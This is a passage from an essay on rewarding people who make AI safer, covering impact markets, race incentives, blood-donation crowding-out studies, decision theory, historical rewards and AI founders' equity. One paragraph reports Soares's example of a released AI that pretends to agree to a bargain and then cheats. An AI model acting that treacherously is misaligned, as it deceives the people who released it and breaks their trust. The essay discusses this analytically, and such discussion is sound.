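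Investors could make this worse. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 forum post, is about markets where people buy certificates in a charitable project and sell them later to funders who like the results. A certificate is worth nothing whether the project turns out useless or disastrous. So if a project would probably do harm but had a 10% chance of turning out well and making its certificate worth $1 million, investors would pay about $100,000 for the certificate today. Careful funders can't prevent this, because investors need only one careless buyer. If there were 20 possible buyers and each had an independent 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one was careless would be 64%.

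A team that was building such a market replied that the risks were real, but that giving up because of them would be like giving up on self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. They also said that if only a tenth of projects succeed, a funder who pays for successes has only a tenth as many projects to evaluate, and that investors with local knowledge can pick the projects.

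Some readers suggested making people post a deposit that they would lose if they did harm, or buy insurance against it. In one of their examples, Bob's project has an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. If he gets $1 million for saving a life and pays nothing for the deaths, he expects to gain $500,000. If he or his insurer must pay $1 million for each death, he expects to lose $500,000 and doesn't start. This works well for ordinary accidents, but it can't deter someone who risks killing everybody, because no insurer would be left to pay and nobody would be left to receive the money.

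Another commenter on Hubinger's post suggested shrinking the shares of reckless people without making anyone suffer. Everyone would start with one share. Someone whose actions would have destroyed the world in two-thirds of the ways events could have gone would keep only a third of theirs. But this gives nobody a selfish reason to spend ten years preventing a disaster, since a person who stays at home keeps a full share. It also depends on the same difficult estimate of how risky an action was.

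A third proposal was to cap the reward at a fairly low level, so that someone who saved the world would get about the same as anyone in the most helpful 1% of people. The cap removes most of the attraction of grand, risky schemes but, as the proposal's author admitted, not all of it. As the table shows, even a premium that makes life only 10% better could lead a selfish founder to prefer his own 14% chance to someone else's 15%.

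Paying the founder the same premium for standing aside as for succeeding himself would help much more. He would then be choosing between a 15% and a 10% chance of the premium, so he would want the most capable person to go ahead, however large the premium was. But it would be hard to tell who really stood aside.

### Racing for the credit

Two founders who are equally close to building an advanced system face a related problem. Suppose six more months of testing would lower the risk of killing everyone from 10% to 5%, but only if both founders do it. Whoever finishes first gets credit that makes his future 100 times as good as an ordinary one, and the other gets an ordinary future. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows how good a future one of them can expect, counting an ordinary future as 1.

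| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Founder tests | 48 | 0.9 |
| Founder rushes | 90 | 45 |

A selfish founder rushes no matter what his rival does, and both end up with 45 when they could have had 48. A very small prize could have a similar effect. Against a careful rival, rushing becomes the better choice once the credit makes the winner's future about 12% better than an ordinary one.

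If the two companies shared the credit equally whatever happened, neither would gain by rushing. This gives rivals another reason to make the kind of deal Forethought describes, in which they agree, before anyone knows who will win, to share future resources. Ordinary share ownership also slightly weakens the incentive to rush. One forum writer argues that founders who have their savings in the stock market will still do well if a competitor wins. The writer adds that losing becomes worse under schemes that take profits from shareholders and let the winning company's chief executive decide how those profits are used.

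A promise of rewards for safety would therefore have to compete with the fortunes that companies already offer for speed. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a forum post by a private donor, thinks that the known types of markets for funding public goods would "totally mishandle" AI alignment. They are very interested in markets that reward past good work, but expect current designs to make the problem worse on balance.

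### Paying people to hold back

Rewards tend to go to people who produce something others can see. When the founder releases a system that cures a disease, the public knows whom to thank. If an engineer decides not to publish a dangerous technique, the public may never hear about the technique or her. A fund that overlooked people like her would encourage talented people to build things even when it would be better to wait.

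But a fund that paid everyone who held back would have no way to limit its costs, because almost anybody could claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet about it. Worse, people might create dangers in order to be paid to stop. In the 2000s, a United Nations climate scheme let factories earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste product that is also a powerful greenhouse gas. Some factories appear to have produced more of it because destroying it was so profitable. Similarly, an AI company that expected to be paid for shelving reckless projects would have a reason to start them.

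A fund could reduce this problem by paying only people who could clearly have gone ahead, lost something by waiting, and left a record of the decision at the time. A company that postponed a finished system for six months of outside tests would qualify, as long as it had not started the project in order to be paid for stopping. An executive who resigned over a release and gave up her shares might also qualify. The campaigner who won the eighteen-month delay has the best evidence, because the delay was public and testers found the fault during it.

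### Does payment displace good motives?

All these calculations assume that a reward adds to the motives people already have. In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying people for blood might lead fewer of them to give it. If he was right, and the same is true of other kinds of help, a premium could put off people like Ruth.

In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested this with 262 students at Gothenburg University in Sweden who had not given blood in the previous five years. They randomly divided the students into three groups and asked them to take the health examination that new donors need. The first group was offered no payment, the second could earn 50 kronor (about $7), and the third could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The table shows how many agreed.

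| Offer | All students | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% |
| 50 kronor, or the same amount to charity | 44% | 53% |

About a third of the men agreed in every group. The differences among all students were small enough to be due to chance, but those among women were statistically significant. This is limited evidence for Titmuss, because the researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and each group contained only about 50 women. When they controlled for students' faculty, the fall among women was no longer significant at the 5% level. The students also knew beforehand that the study was about blood donation, which may have attracted people with an unusual interest in it.

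Larger studies of real donations offer more support for rewards. The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim offered gift cards to some of nearly 100,000 people in the United States. The offers made people more likely to give blood, and larger cards worked better. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) reports that the economists found no decline in the quality of the blood, which Titmuss had also worried about. But donors who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. Macis also points out that fewer than 10% of people give blood even in rich countries, which suggests that altruism may not be enough.

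Small rewards may be the most likely to backfire. Mellström and Johannesson describe earlier experiments by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which people answered fewer IQ test questions correctly when paid a small fee for each answer, and Israeli pupils collected less for charity when offered a little money. Performance seemed to improve again when the payment was larger. If safety researchers behave the same way, a token bonus could be worse than none, and an effective one might have to be fairly large. However, in a Swiss survey, people were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes if they were offered compensation, and the amount made no significant difference.

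None of these people was choosing a career. A student who refuses $7 for a blood test loses very little, while Ruth gave up $240,000 a year. A decent salary might have kept other people like her in the field without insulting anyone. The Swedish charity option may be more useful as a model for premiums. Of the 39 students who agreed when offered that choice, 29 gave the money away. A fund could let contributors send their premium to a cause to show that they had not done the work for the money. If the premium were large enough, though, choosing the cause would also give them influence.

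## Can a reward decided afterwards be owed, or motivate anyone?

A promise can change what people do in 2026, but nobody promised the researcher anything when she started in 2012. When someone decides in 2045 whether to pay her, she will have finished the work long ago, and her method will protect people just as well if she gets nothing.

Suppose the work left her 3 worse off, the public gained 100 from it, and a premium of 10 would have more than made up for her loss. If the public pays, she ends up 7 ahead and the public 90 ahead, so both do better than if she had become a violinist. But in 2045 the public already has its 100 and can keep all of it. A payer who considers only the payment's future effects will keep the money. If the researcher foresees this in 2012 and cares only about money, she will take up the violin, and the public will miss out on the gains from her work.

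People repay past favours every day, mostly for ordinary reasons. Governments repay old loans because they want to borrow again. Tourists tip waiters they will never see again because it is customary, and someone who feels grateful may want to give something back without calculating what they will gain.

Reputation will probably be the weakest of these motives in 2045. One reason for a town to reward its lifeboat crew is that it will need a crew next winter, but humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligence only once. Habit and decency don't depend on needing help again, but they developed around favours of ordinary size, and it is hard to know how to apply them when a stranger has helped to save eight billion people.

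The law offers the researcher little help. Courts generally won't enforce a promise to pay for something already done, because the person didn't do it in exchange for the promise, but there are exceptions. In 1925 Joe Webb, an Alabama mill worker, was dropping a 75-pound block of wood from an upper floor when he saw McGowin below. Webb held on to the block to steer it away from him, fell with it, and was disabled for life. McGowin promised to pay him $15 every two weeks for the rest of Webb's life, and did so until his own death more than eight years later. When McGowin's estate stopped paying, a court ruled that the promise was binding.

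So a promise made after the deed can sometimes create a debt. If humanity promised the researcher a galaxy in 2044, it would have a duty to hand it over in 2045.

### Paying because you are the kind of person who pays

Under causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice, people should compare the effects of the acts open to them now, so they should keep the money. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rival theory. Under it, people should consider what would happen if their whole way of deciding led to a different choice, including what anyone who accurately predicted their choice would have predicted instead.

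Their clearest example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She has no way to make him pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1 million.

Under causal decision theory, he should keep the $1,000 once he is safely in the city. But if he knows he would keep it, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him in the desert.

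| What he would do in the city | Chance of getting a lift | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the $1,000 | 99% | $10,990 |
| Keep the $1,000 | 1% | $990,000 |

Under functional decision theory, he should therefore pay, even when he is standing at the cash machine and the driver can do nothing to him. With these figures, paying is the better policy even if the driver's predictions are right only slightly more than 50% of the time.

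A defender of the causal theory can answer that once the passenger has had his lift, paying the $1,000 gains him nothing, and that he should have committed himself to paying beforehand if he could. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that if it is rational to commit yourself to an action, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had.

Philosophers have not settled this. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) still defends the causal theory, and Sjölander (2026) writes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that decades of debate about such cases have produced no consensus. The philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal thinks their theory is wrong. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he asked for major revisions and the editors then rejected the paper. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit a gap in their theory. It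 requires people to reason about what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result, for example if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

In the AI version, the public of 2045 is the man at the cash machine and the researcher is the driver. The argument for paying her goes like this:

1. In the 2020s, humanity needs help from people who could be doing something else.
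2. Some of them decide whether to help by predicting whether people in 2045 will reward them.
3. If their predictions are accurate, a humanity that would pay gets more help than one that wouldn't.
4. People in 2045 should therefore be the kind who pay, although each payment is by then a pure cost.

Whether the public gains from being willing to reward contributors later depends on how well contributors can predict that willingness. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and the rewards would cost 1. If the chance of a good outcome is 60% whether or not the public would pay, the expected value is 59.4 if it would and 60 if it wouldn't. But if contributors can predict that the public would pay, and their extra help raises the chance to 62%, the expected value is about 61.4. Being willing to pay is worthwhile if it raises the chance above about 60.6%, so a small reward can be justified even if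 contributors' efforts now depend only weakly on what the public will do in 2045.

The researcher's expectation of a reward may not depend on whether the public will actually pay one. Suppose she expects it because she read a hopeful forum post. She would have read the same post, and worked just as hard, even if the public of 2045 were going to keep everything. Her hope motivated her, but it gives the public no reason of this kind to pay.

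Soares makes a similar point about bargains with AI systems. Suppose someone releases a powerful AI because it looks about 50% likely to hand over half the universe later. He would have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI loses nothing by cheating him. For the bargain to work, he would have to understand the AI well enough to release it only if it would keep its side. Soares thinks people often wrongly assume that agents who follow theories like his are nice to one another.

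Predicting people is easier than predicting an alien mind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling how someone decides to judging them by their reputation, and a driver who had known the man for years would hardly need a lie detector. Many of the voters of 2045 are already adults, so the researcher can ask them what they intend and look at how they have treated people who helped them. But she can't be confident that they will be in charge.

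### Leake's claim

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI safety group Orthogonal, thinks this sort of reasoning already gives people a reason to help. Leake argues that if advanced AI goes well, money saved beforehand won't matter much, and the best way to get a share of the future is probably to help slow AI down. Whoever makes AI safe will have succeeded because other people bought them time. If they follow functional decision theory or a related theory, they will repay those people, since agents who reliably do so succeed more often. Those repaid would include campaigners, whom most reward schemes overlook.

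A commenter objected that Leake has no idea who will control the future. The commenter argued that nobody can tell in advance whether that person or AI will reward contributors, so their help can't depend on it, and that whoever has already taken control has no reason to reward help that would have come anyway. Leake replied that contributors don't need certainty, because they can think it fairly likely that whoever ends up in charge will reward them, and weigh that chance like any other. The commenter accepted that this might happen, but thought the reward would come from a liking for reciprocity rather than self-interest.

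Both seem to be partly right. A 10% chance of a fortune can motivate the campaigner, so Leake has explained why somebody might help. It is harder to explain why the winner would pay. If the campaigner would have made the same guess about any winner, a selfish winner can keep the money, and only one who believes in fairness or gratitude will pay. Leake's argument is strongest when people already know the winner's habits. Leake mentions Yudkowsky as someone who would reliably repay help even if he didn't value reciprocity for its own sake.

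The commenter also thought that such agents would repay only people whose help was conditional. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes simple programs that examine each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One, FairBot, cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate with it. Another, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and FairBot but takes advantage of a program that always cooperates.

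If the winner behaves like PrudentBot, Ruth gets nothing. She would have spent fifteen years on AI safety whether or not anyone paid her, so paying her brings no extra help. The same winner gives a fortune to a mercenary who studied the likely winners carefully and would not have helped if they had looked stingy. Most people who believe in desert would reward Ruth instead of the mercenary.

If the winner can't tell people like Ruth from the mercenaries, or thinks that refusing to reward people like her would make the mercenaries suspicious, it may be simplest to reward everyone who helped. But a superintelligence would probably be good at telling them apart.

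### A 70% guess

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, asked on a forum what "responsible retirement planning" means if property rights may not survive advanced AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that if things went well, many people would want to reward those who had helped. He expected to spend a good part of his own resources that way. He was not very worried about keeping records, because he expected a superintelligent humanity to be very good at finding out what people did and whether it helped.

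Kwa was pessimistic. He said that large material rewards of this kind are rare in history and that most people don't accept a decision theory under which rewarding a one-time deed afterwards creates an incentive. For the incentive to work, both the people giving the rewards and the contributors would have to believe in it as they now believe in property. He would feel much better if an AI company, a country or anyone else with substantial control over the future had ever mentioned a rate of at least 10⁻⁸ of all reachable resources per "microdoom" averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of doom.

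With ten billion people, that is a hundred equal shares. If the researcher's method lowered the chance of doom by one in ten thousand, she averted 100 microdooms and would receive a millionth of everything, or 10,000 equal shares. Turning certain doom into certain safety would avert a million microdooms, so total rewards can't exceed 1% of everything, provided no reduction is counted twice.

Habryka replied that people reward past achievements all the time. Prizes are the usual way to hand out status, and a manager who refused to reward good work because it was a one-off would seem "mildly sociopathic". Another participant answered that no workplace he knew of rewards people who have already left. Kwa added that employees can rely on an employer who has a reputation to lose, and that the real parallel would be a government that had already announced it would give out galaxies. Habryka thought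 the instinct went deeper than reputation, because most people feel they shouldn't cheat even in the last round of a game. If they did, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Kwa answered that people have this norm because being trustworthy is useful, and that it may not extend to following a theory about rewards across time.

They also disagreed about decision theory. Habryka is very confident that any decision theory that rules out all such incentives is false, and he expects much smarter people to see this, just as educated people came to accept evolution. Wei Dai called this far too confident. He wrote that the existing theories may be on the wrong track, and that being clever is different from being good at philosophy. Nobody has managed to formalise these theories, so nobody can calculate what they imply for a human dealing with a superintelligence,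 and even the few people who like them disagree about this kind of case. The correct theory might imply that later rewards give people alive today practically no incentive.

Habryka agreed that this was possible but unlikely. He estimated that if humanity gets through the transition well, there is about a 70% chance that future civilisations will spend "a decent amount of resources" on rewards of this kind.

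Someone who thought a good outcome only 50% likely would have to halve the 70% to 35%, and the figure doesn't cover who would get paid or how much. If a decent amount meant 1% of everything, shared among ten million contributors, each would get about ten ordinary shares. Dai's doubts matter less to the forecast than to the argument for it, because people in 2045 might pay out of gratitude without having heard of decision theory. But a researcher who wants to rely in 2026 on being paid later needs to know how many people will feel that way, and the 70% is one person's guess about that.

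### Letting investors do the waiting

Kwa offered to sell Habryka shares in his future prizes if Habryka thought they would be worth at least 1% of the good Kwa did. Kwa suspected they wouldn't make a deal, because money is so useful now. But such a sale would solve the contributor's half of the timing problem, since she would get paid today and the buyer would bear the uncertainty about what happens in 2045.

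Impact markets let investors buy such claims through certificates of impact, a system that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed. Anyone who does something good may issue one certificate for it. Funders who join the system treat owning the certificate as the same as having done the deed themselves, so if they would spend $100 to make something happen, they should pay up to $100 for the certificate of someone who has already done it.

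Suppose a safety project costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being worth $1 million to a charitable fund. On average it is worth $200,000, so it is a good project. The table shows how the fund does if it pays for the project itself, and if an investor pays and the fund buys the certificate afterwards.

| What the fund does | Fund spends, on average | Fund gains, on average | Investor gains, on average |
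|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the $100,000 at the start | $100,000 | $100,000 | no investor |
| Pays $1 million if the project works | $200,000 | nothing | $100,000 |
| Pays $600,000 if the project works | $120,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, objects to the arrangement in the middle row. In his example, Alice needs $1 for a project that would produce $10 of good. An ordinary funder gives her the $1 and is $9 better off. Under a certificate system, whichever investor reads her proposal first pays the $1 and later collects $10 from the funder, so the funder gains nothing by its own standards. Likewise, a public that paid contributors the full value of what they did would be no better off than if they had never helped.

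Paying less, as in the last row, leaves something for the fund, but the fund then has to estimate what the odds were. Stein-Perlman considered a rule like this and gave it up. Suppose Bob's project costs $10, would be worth $100 if it worked, and has a 1% chance by the fund's estimate. An investor who knows the odds are better pays for it, and it works. If the fund divides the cost by its 1% estimate, it owes $1,000 for something worth $100.

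Christiano expected competition to solve part of this, because nobody would pay more for a certificate than it would cost to do the same good another way. That helps when many people can do the work, but if only one researcher could have found a method, the price of its certificate could stay close to the method's full value.

A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy it either. The investor will count on the reward only if they trust the fund to keep its word. Optimism, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, has already set up a scheme to reward useful work afterwards. Its designers included Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argued that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

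Optimism paid out large amounts of its own currency, OP, through its Retro Funding scheme. According to Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, the people doing the work strongly preferred regular, predictable payments to large, rare ones, and frequent changes to the formula made it hard for them to rely on the scheme. Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended cutting the next round's budget from 16 million OP to 5 million, partly because the scheme had yet to prove itself over the long run. In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* announced a pause of at least 12 months and said that Optimism might use some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for these rewards for something else.

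Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* (2026) made a similar proposal for a separate pool of OP set aside for ordinary users. One user complained, "This was promised to users."

Optimism's plans changed within about five years, even though it had announced its scheme, reserved the money and paid people several times. The researcher has to rely for almost twenty years on a public that has announced nothing. A donor could make a more reliable promise by putting money into an independent trust now, with written rules about who qualifies and no power to spend it on anything else.

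### What Harrison, Jenner and the veterans received

Kwa's claim about history is easier to check than Habryka's forecast. Three well-known cases show how governments have behaved after someone did them a great service.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, spent decades building timekeepers accurate enough to do it. Royal Museums Greenwich holds a Navy account that lists several payments to him between 1737 and 1764 for development and testing. These were advances that kept him working rather than rewards for finished work. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his fourth timekeeper gave a position off by 9.6 miles, within the Act's strictest limit of about 30.

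Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* reports that the officials in charge agreed he had met the limit, but recommended giving him £10,000 once he had explained how the timekeeper worked, and the rest only after other makers had shown they could produce similar ones. Harrison and his son thought he had already earned the full sum and that the officials had unfairly changed the rules. Parliament made the new terms law in 1765. The Naval Historical Society of Australia records that the payment that October brought him up to £10,000, including a £2,500 advance, on condition that he hand over all four timekeepers.

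Harrison got another £8,750 in June 1773, when he was 80. Yorkshire Almanac's *Parliament belatedly awards John Harrison part of the prize due to him* (2026) reproduces the official wording, which calls it "a further reward and encouragement". The officials reasonably worried that a single marvellous clock would not help the rest of the navy. But Harrison waited nine years after the successful voyage for most of the second half of the prize, even though an Act of Parliament supported his claim.

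Edward Jenner's reward is a better example of one that nobody had promised. He published his evidence that cowpox protects people from smallpox in 1798, and later petitioned Parliament for a reward. The House of Commons voted him £10,000 on 2 June 1802 (Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical, *Proceedings in Parliament*). Two days later the Bristol doctor Thomas Beddoes wrote to a medical journal that he was "deeply mortified" by how small the sum was (*Thomas Beddoes to the Editors of The Medical and Physical Journal*).

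In 1807 the Commons considered a further grant to Jenner. In Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the member who proposed it called it "liberal and just to the individual". He appealed to what Jenner deserved, and admitted that nothing was so difficult as finding a standard for the amount. History Weblog's *Jenner Introduces Vaccination* (2018) reports that he proposed £10,000 and that another member moved to double it. That motion passed by 13 votes, so Jenner would have received half as much if seven members had voted the other way.

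Jenner's £30,000 made him rich. But smallpox was killing about 400,000 Europeans a year, so the award came to one shilling and sixpence for each death in a single year. In 1814 Parliament voted the Duke of Wellington £400,000 for his victories over Napoleon's armies, more than thirteen times what it had given Jenner.

American soldiers who fought in the Revolutionary War waited much longer. In 1780 Congress promised half pay for life to officers who served until the end of the war. In 1783 it replaced this with five years' full pay, paid in certificates because it had no money. Many officers sold theirs to speculators for a small fraction of their face value. When the new federal government honoured the certificates in the 1790s, it paid whoever then held them.

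Ordinary soldiers were promised a pension only if they were disabled. In 1818, 35 years after the Revolutionary War ended, Congress gave one to veterans of the regular army who had served at least nine months and were in need. Privates got $8 a month. The pensions cost much more than Congress had expected, and in 1820 it began requiring veterans to prove that they were poor. It waited until 1832 to offer full pay for life to nearly everyone who had served two years, rich or poor, including members of local militias.

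These cases give Kwa's view some support. A promise made beforehand didn't guarantee prompt or full payment, and the rewards that nobody had promised were small next to the benefit. But Parliament and Congress still chose to pay people who could not have forced them to. The cases are also famous, so they probably make rewards look more common than they were.

Britain would need more inventors and doctors, and the United States would need more soldiers, so both governments could have been paying partly to encourage future ones. There are few historical examples of a payer that no longer needed anyone's help. But Parliament and Congress had to tax people who were often poor, while a public as rich as the one in *AI 2040* could give every contributor a fortune without noticing the expense.

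Delay would also matter less. A soldier who was 20 when the Revolutionary War ended was 69 by the time of the 1832 law, and most of the men he had served with were dead. If medicine in 2045 lets people live for centuries, a public that took fifty years to decide could still reward almost everyone who had helped.

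## What builders already own, and whether they may keep it

Some contributors will benefit whether or not anyone decides to reward them, because they own shares. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in such a sale, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

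Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares for roughly $280 million and kept about 240 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price, each remaining stake was worth about $23 billion, and all seven together about $163 billion.

Employees did well too, though their gains depend heavily on when they joined. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average, once the options become usable. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees own more than $100 million each. Another firm, Sacra, gives lower figures. Both firms rely on models because Anthropic doesn't disclose individual payouts.

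Hill's chief executive expects people who took very junior jobs early on to end up richer than senior people who joined just before the sale. So an office assistant hired in 2023 may own more than a safety researcher hired in 2026 who found something important.

The most powerful shares in Anthropic pay their holders nothing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of share, three of which carry votes but no right to profits. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders, has a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, has a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

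Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC casts its votes, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the votes. If all seven agreed, they would have about 61% of the votes while owning about 9% of the company.

The trust is the main check on them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. It began with the power to choose one of five directors, and this was due to rise to three. It can't dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors who could. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for the sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that,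 under the published plans, directors would still have to follow the company's rules about benefiting the public if the trust's special share went away.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At the first day's price, the pledged shares are worth about $130 billion, and each founder would keep about $4.7 billion. They would lose little control by giving the shares away, because the 50.1% vote does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. The pledges are voluntary, revocable and legally unenforceable, according to Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions*.

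Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the law professor Steven Dean points out that the fund does not have to pay anything out, and that Anthropic could take all the money back. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic has promised to publish accounts of the fund's activities and to keep its shares out of lobbying and politics.

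If the founders keep their word, they will make some of the largest gifts in history. But a pledge to give away a percentage doesn't cap what they keep, because that amount grows with the company. Suppose Anthropic ended up with a tenth of the world's wealth, and the founders' stakes grew in proportion. A founder who had given away 80% would still own about 0.027% of the world's wealth, which is more than two million times an equal share.

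### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, once addressed this problem by capping its investors' profits. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that ran on donations, and in 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money. According to Astral Codex Ten, investors could make up to 100 times what they put in, and all further profits would go to the nonprofit. Somebody who invested $10 million could get at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became.

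When OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this made the foundation one of the richest charities ever. According to OpenAI, Microsoft got roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. The foundation still controls the business. It also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is above a set level after 15 years.

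Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped claims of investors and staff added up to $1 trillion, an invented round number. The table leaves out the warrant, which would add something to the last column.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
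| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

With these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. Charity therefore gets more if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but less if it becomes worth a large share of the world's wealth, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. Fortune (2025) reported critics' objections that profits meant for a charitable purpose would go to investors, cofounders and employees. The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for helping society cope with the disruption AI may cause.

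OpenAI has since sold more shares, which reduces the percentage held by existing owners who don't buy more. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports the first part of another round in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, owned no shares as of February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). Evidently, someone can run an AI company and have great influence over the technology without a founder's fortune.

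### People who get no shares

Ruth worked for a charity, so she has no shares. Neither does a university researcher whose published method every AI company uses for free. A government official who tests AI systems usually can't own shares in the companies she tests, and it would be alarming if she did. The campaigner is even worse off, because if she wins a delay, the founder's shares will probably fall, and she would lose money on any she had bought.

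People who gave money to OpenAI when it was only a charity don't own any of it either. One of them, Elon Musk, sued its leaders for allegedly deceiving him. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a California jury found against him in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether his complaint was valid.

Ownership also rewards people who contributed nothing, since nobody designed it to measure who made the future safer. The best defence of ownership doesn't depend on it measuring that.

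### Nozick and the basketball player

Robert Nozick thought that the justice of a distribution of wealth depends only on how it came about. People are entitled to something if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if someone who was entitled to it gave or sold it to them. If somebody broke these rules in the past, others should correct the injustice.

Nozick's best-known example begins with whatever distribution you think is fairest. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million fans pay it over a season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Every fan was entitled to their 25 cents and chose to hand it over, so Nozick asks what anyone could object to. Keeping the original distribution would mean stopping people from giving Chamberlain their money, or continually taking it back from him.

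The founder can say the same. Investors chose to buy his shares and customers chose to pay for his systems. On this view, he needn't show that he did more good than the researcher, or any good at all, and the size of the sum doesn't matter. The editorial in Washington Jewish Week similarly argues that the enormous size of AI donors' gifts doesn't give the public an inherent claim to direct them.

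This is a strong argument, but Nozick's own conditions may weaken the founder's claim. One is that every step in acquiring the property has to be fair. If AI companies took people's writing without a right to it, or if a charity's property went to private owners for too little, later sales between willing buyers and sellers don't fix that. Regulators approved OpenAI's restructuring, which is better evidence that it was legal than that it was fair.

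Nozick also thought societies could restrict people who put others at risk. He thought they could forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, even though that person might never hurt anybody, as long as they compensated the person for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, the public could have stopped a founder who thought his work had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, perhaps with some compensation. It is less clear what he owes the public for a risk that never caused harm.

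The condition on taking things nobody owns matters most for the far future. Nozick thought no one could claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they liked. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of ordinary chemicals may charge what he likes, because he leaves others no worse off than if he had never made it. The founder's AI systems look like the drug, but galaxies look more like the water hole, since nobody made them and only a limited number are within reach.

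The founder might reply that his taking a thousand galaxies leaves the bus driver no worse off, because without his technology she could never have reached one. That is true if nobody else could have built it. If a rival would have built it two years later, she can reach a galaxy two years sooner but has lost her chance at the thousand he took.

### What could shareholders expect?

Rawls thought that people should receive what fair rules have led them to expect, which gives the founder a narrower claim. If he built a company because the law allowed him to own it, the government would wrong him by taking it without warning.

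The rules a founder relied on included taxes, and everyone knows tax rates change. For Rawls, then, his expectation that rates would never rise would not be legitimate. Nozick thought taxing people's earnings was "on a par with forced labor", so for him a higher rate would be a further wrong.

It also matters how much people expected. The Anthropic employee with $1 million of options in 2024 could reasonably hope for a few million dollars. Weinberg notes that such people had little reason then to imagine how big the company would become. If a new tax took half of the $66 million, she would still have $33 million, many times more than she was counting on when she took the job. She could complain that the tax was unfair compared with how other rich people were treated, but she could hardly complain that it had upset her plans.

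AI companies have also given their investors plain warnings. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic states in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests and could lower the value of its ordinary shares. OpenAI used to advise investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Investors who accepted those terms can't claim that anyone promised them a vast share of the future's resources.

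### Do ordinary rules bind when the prize is everything?

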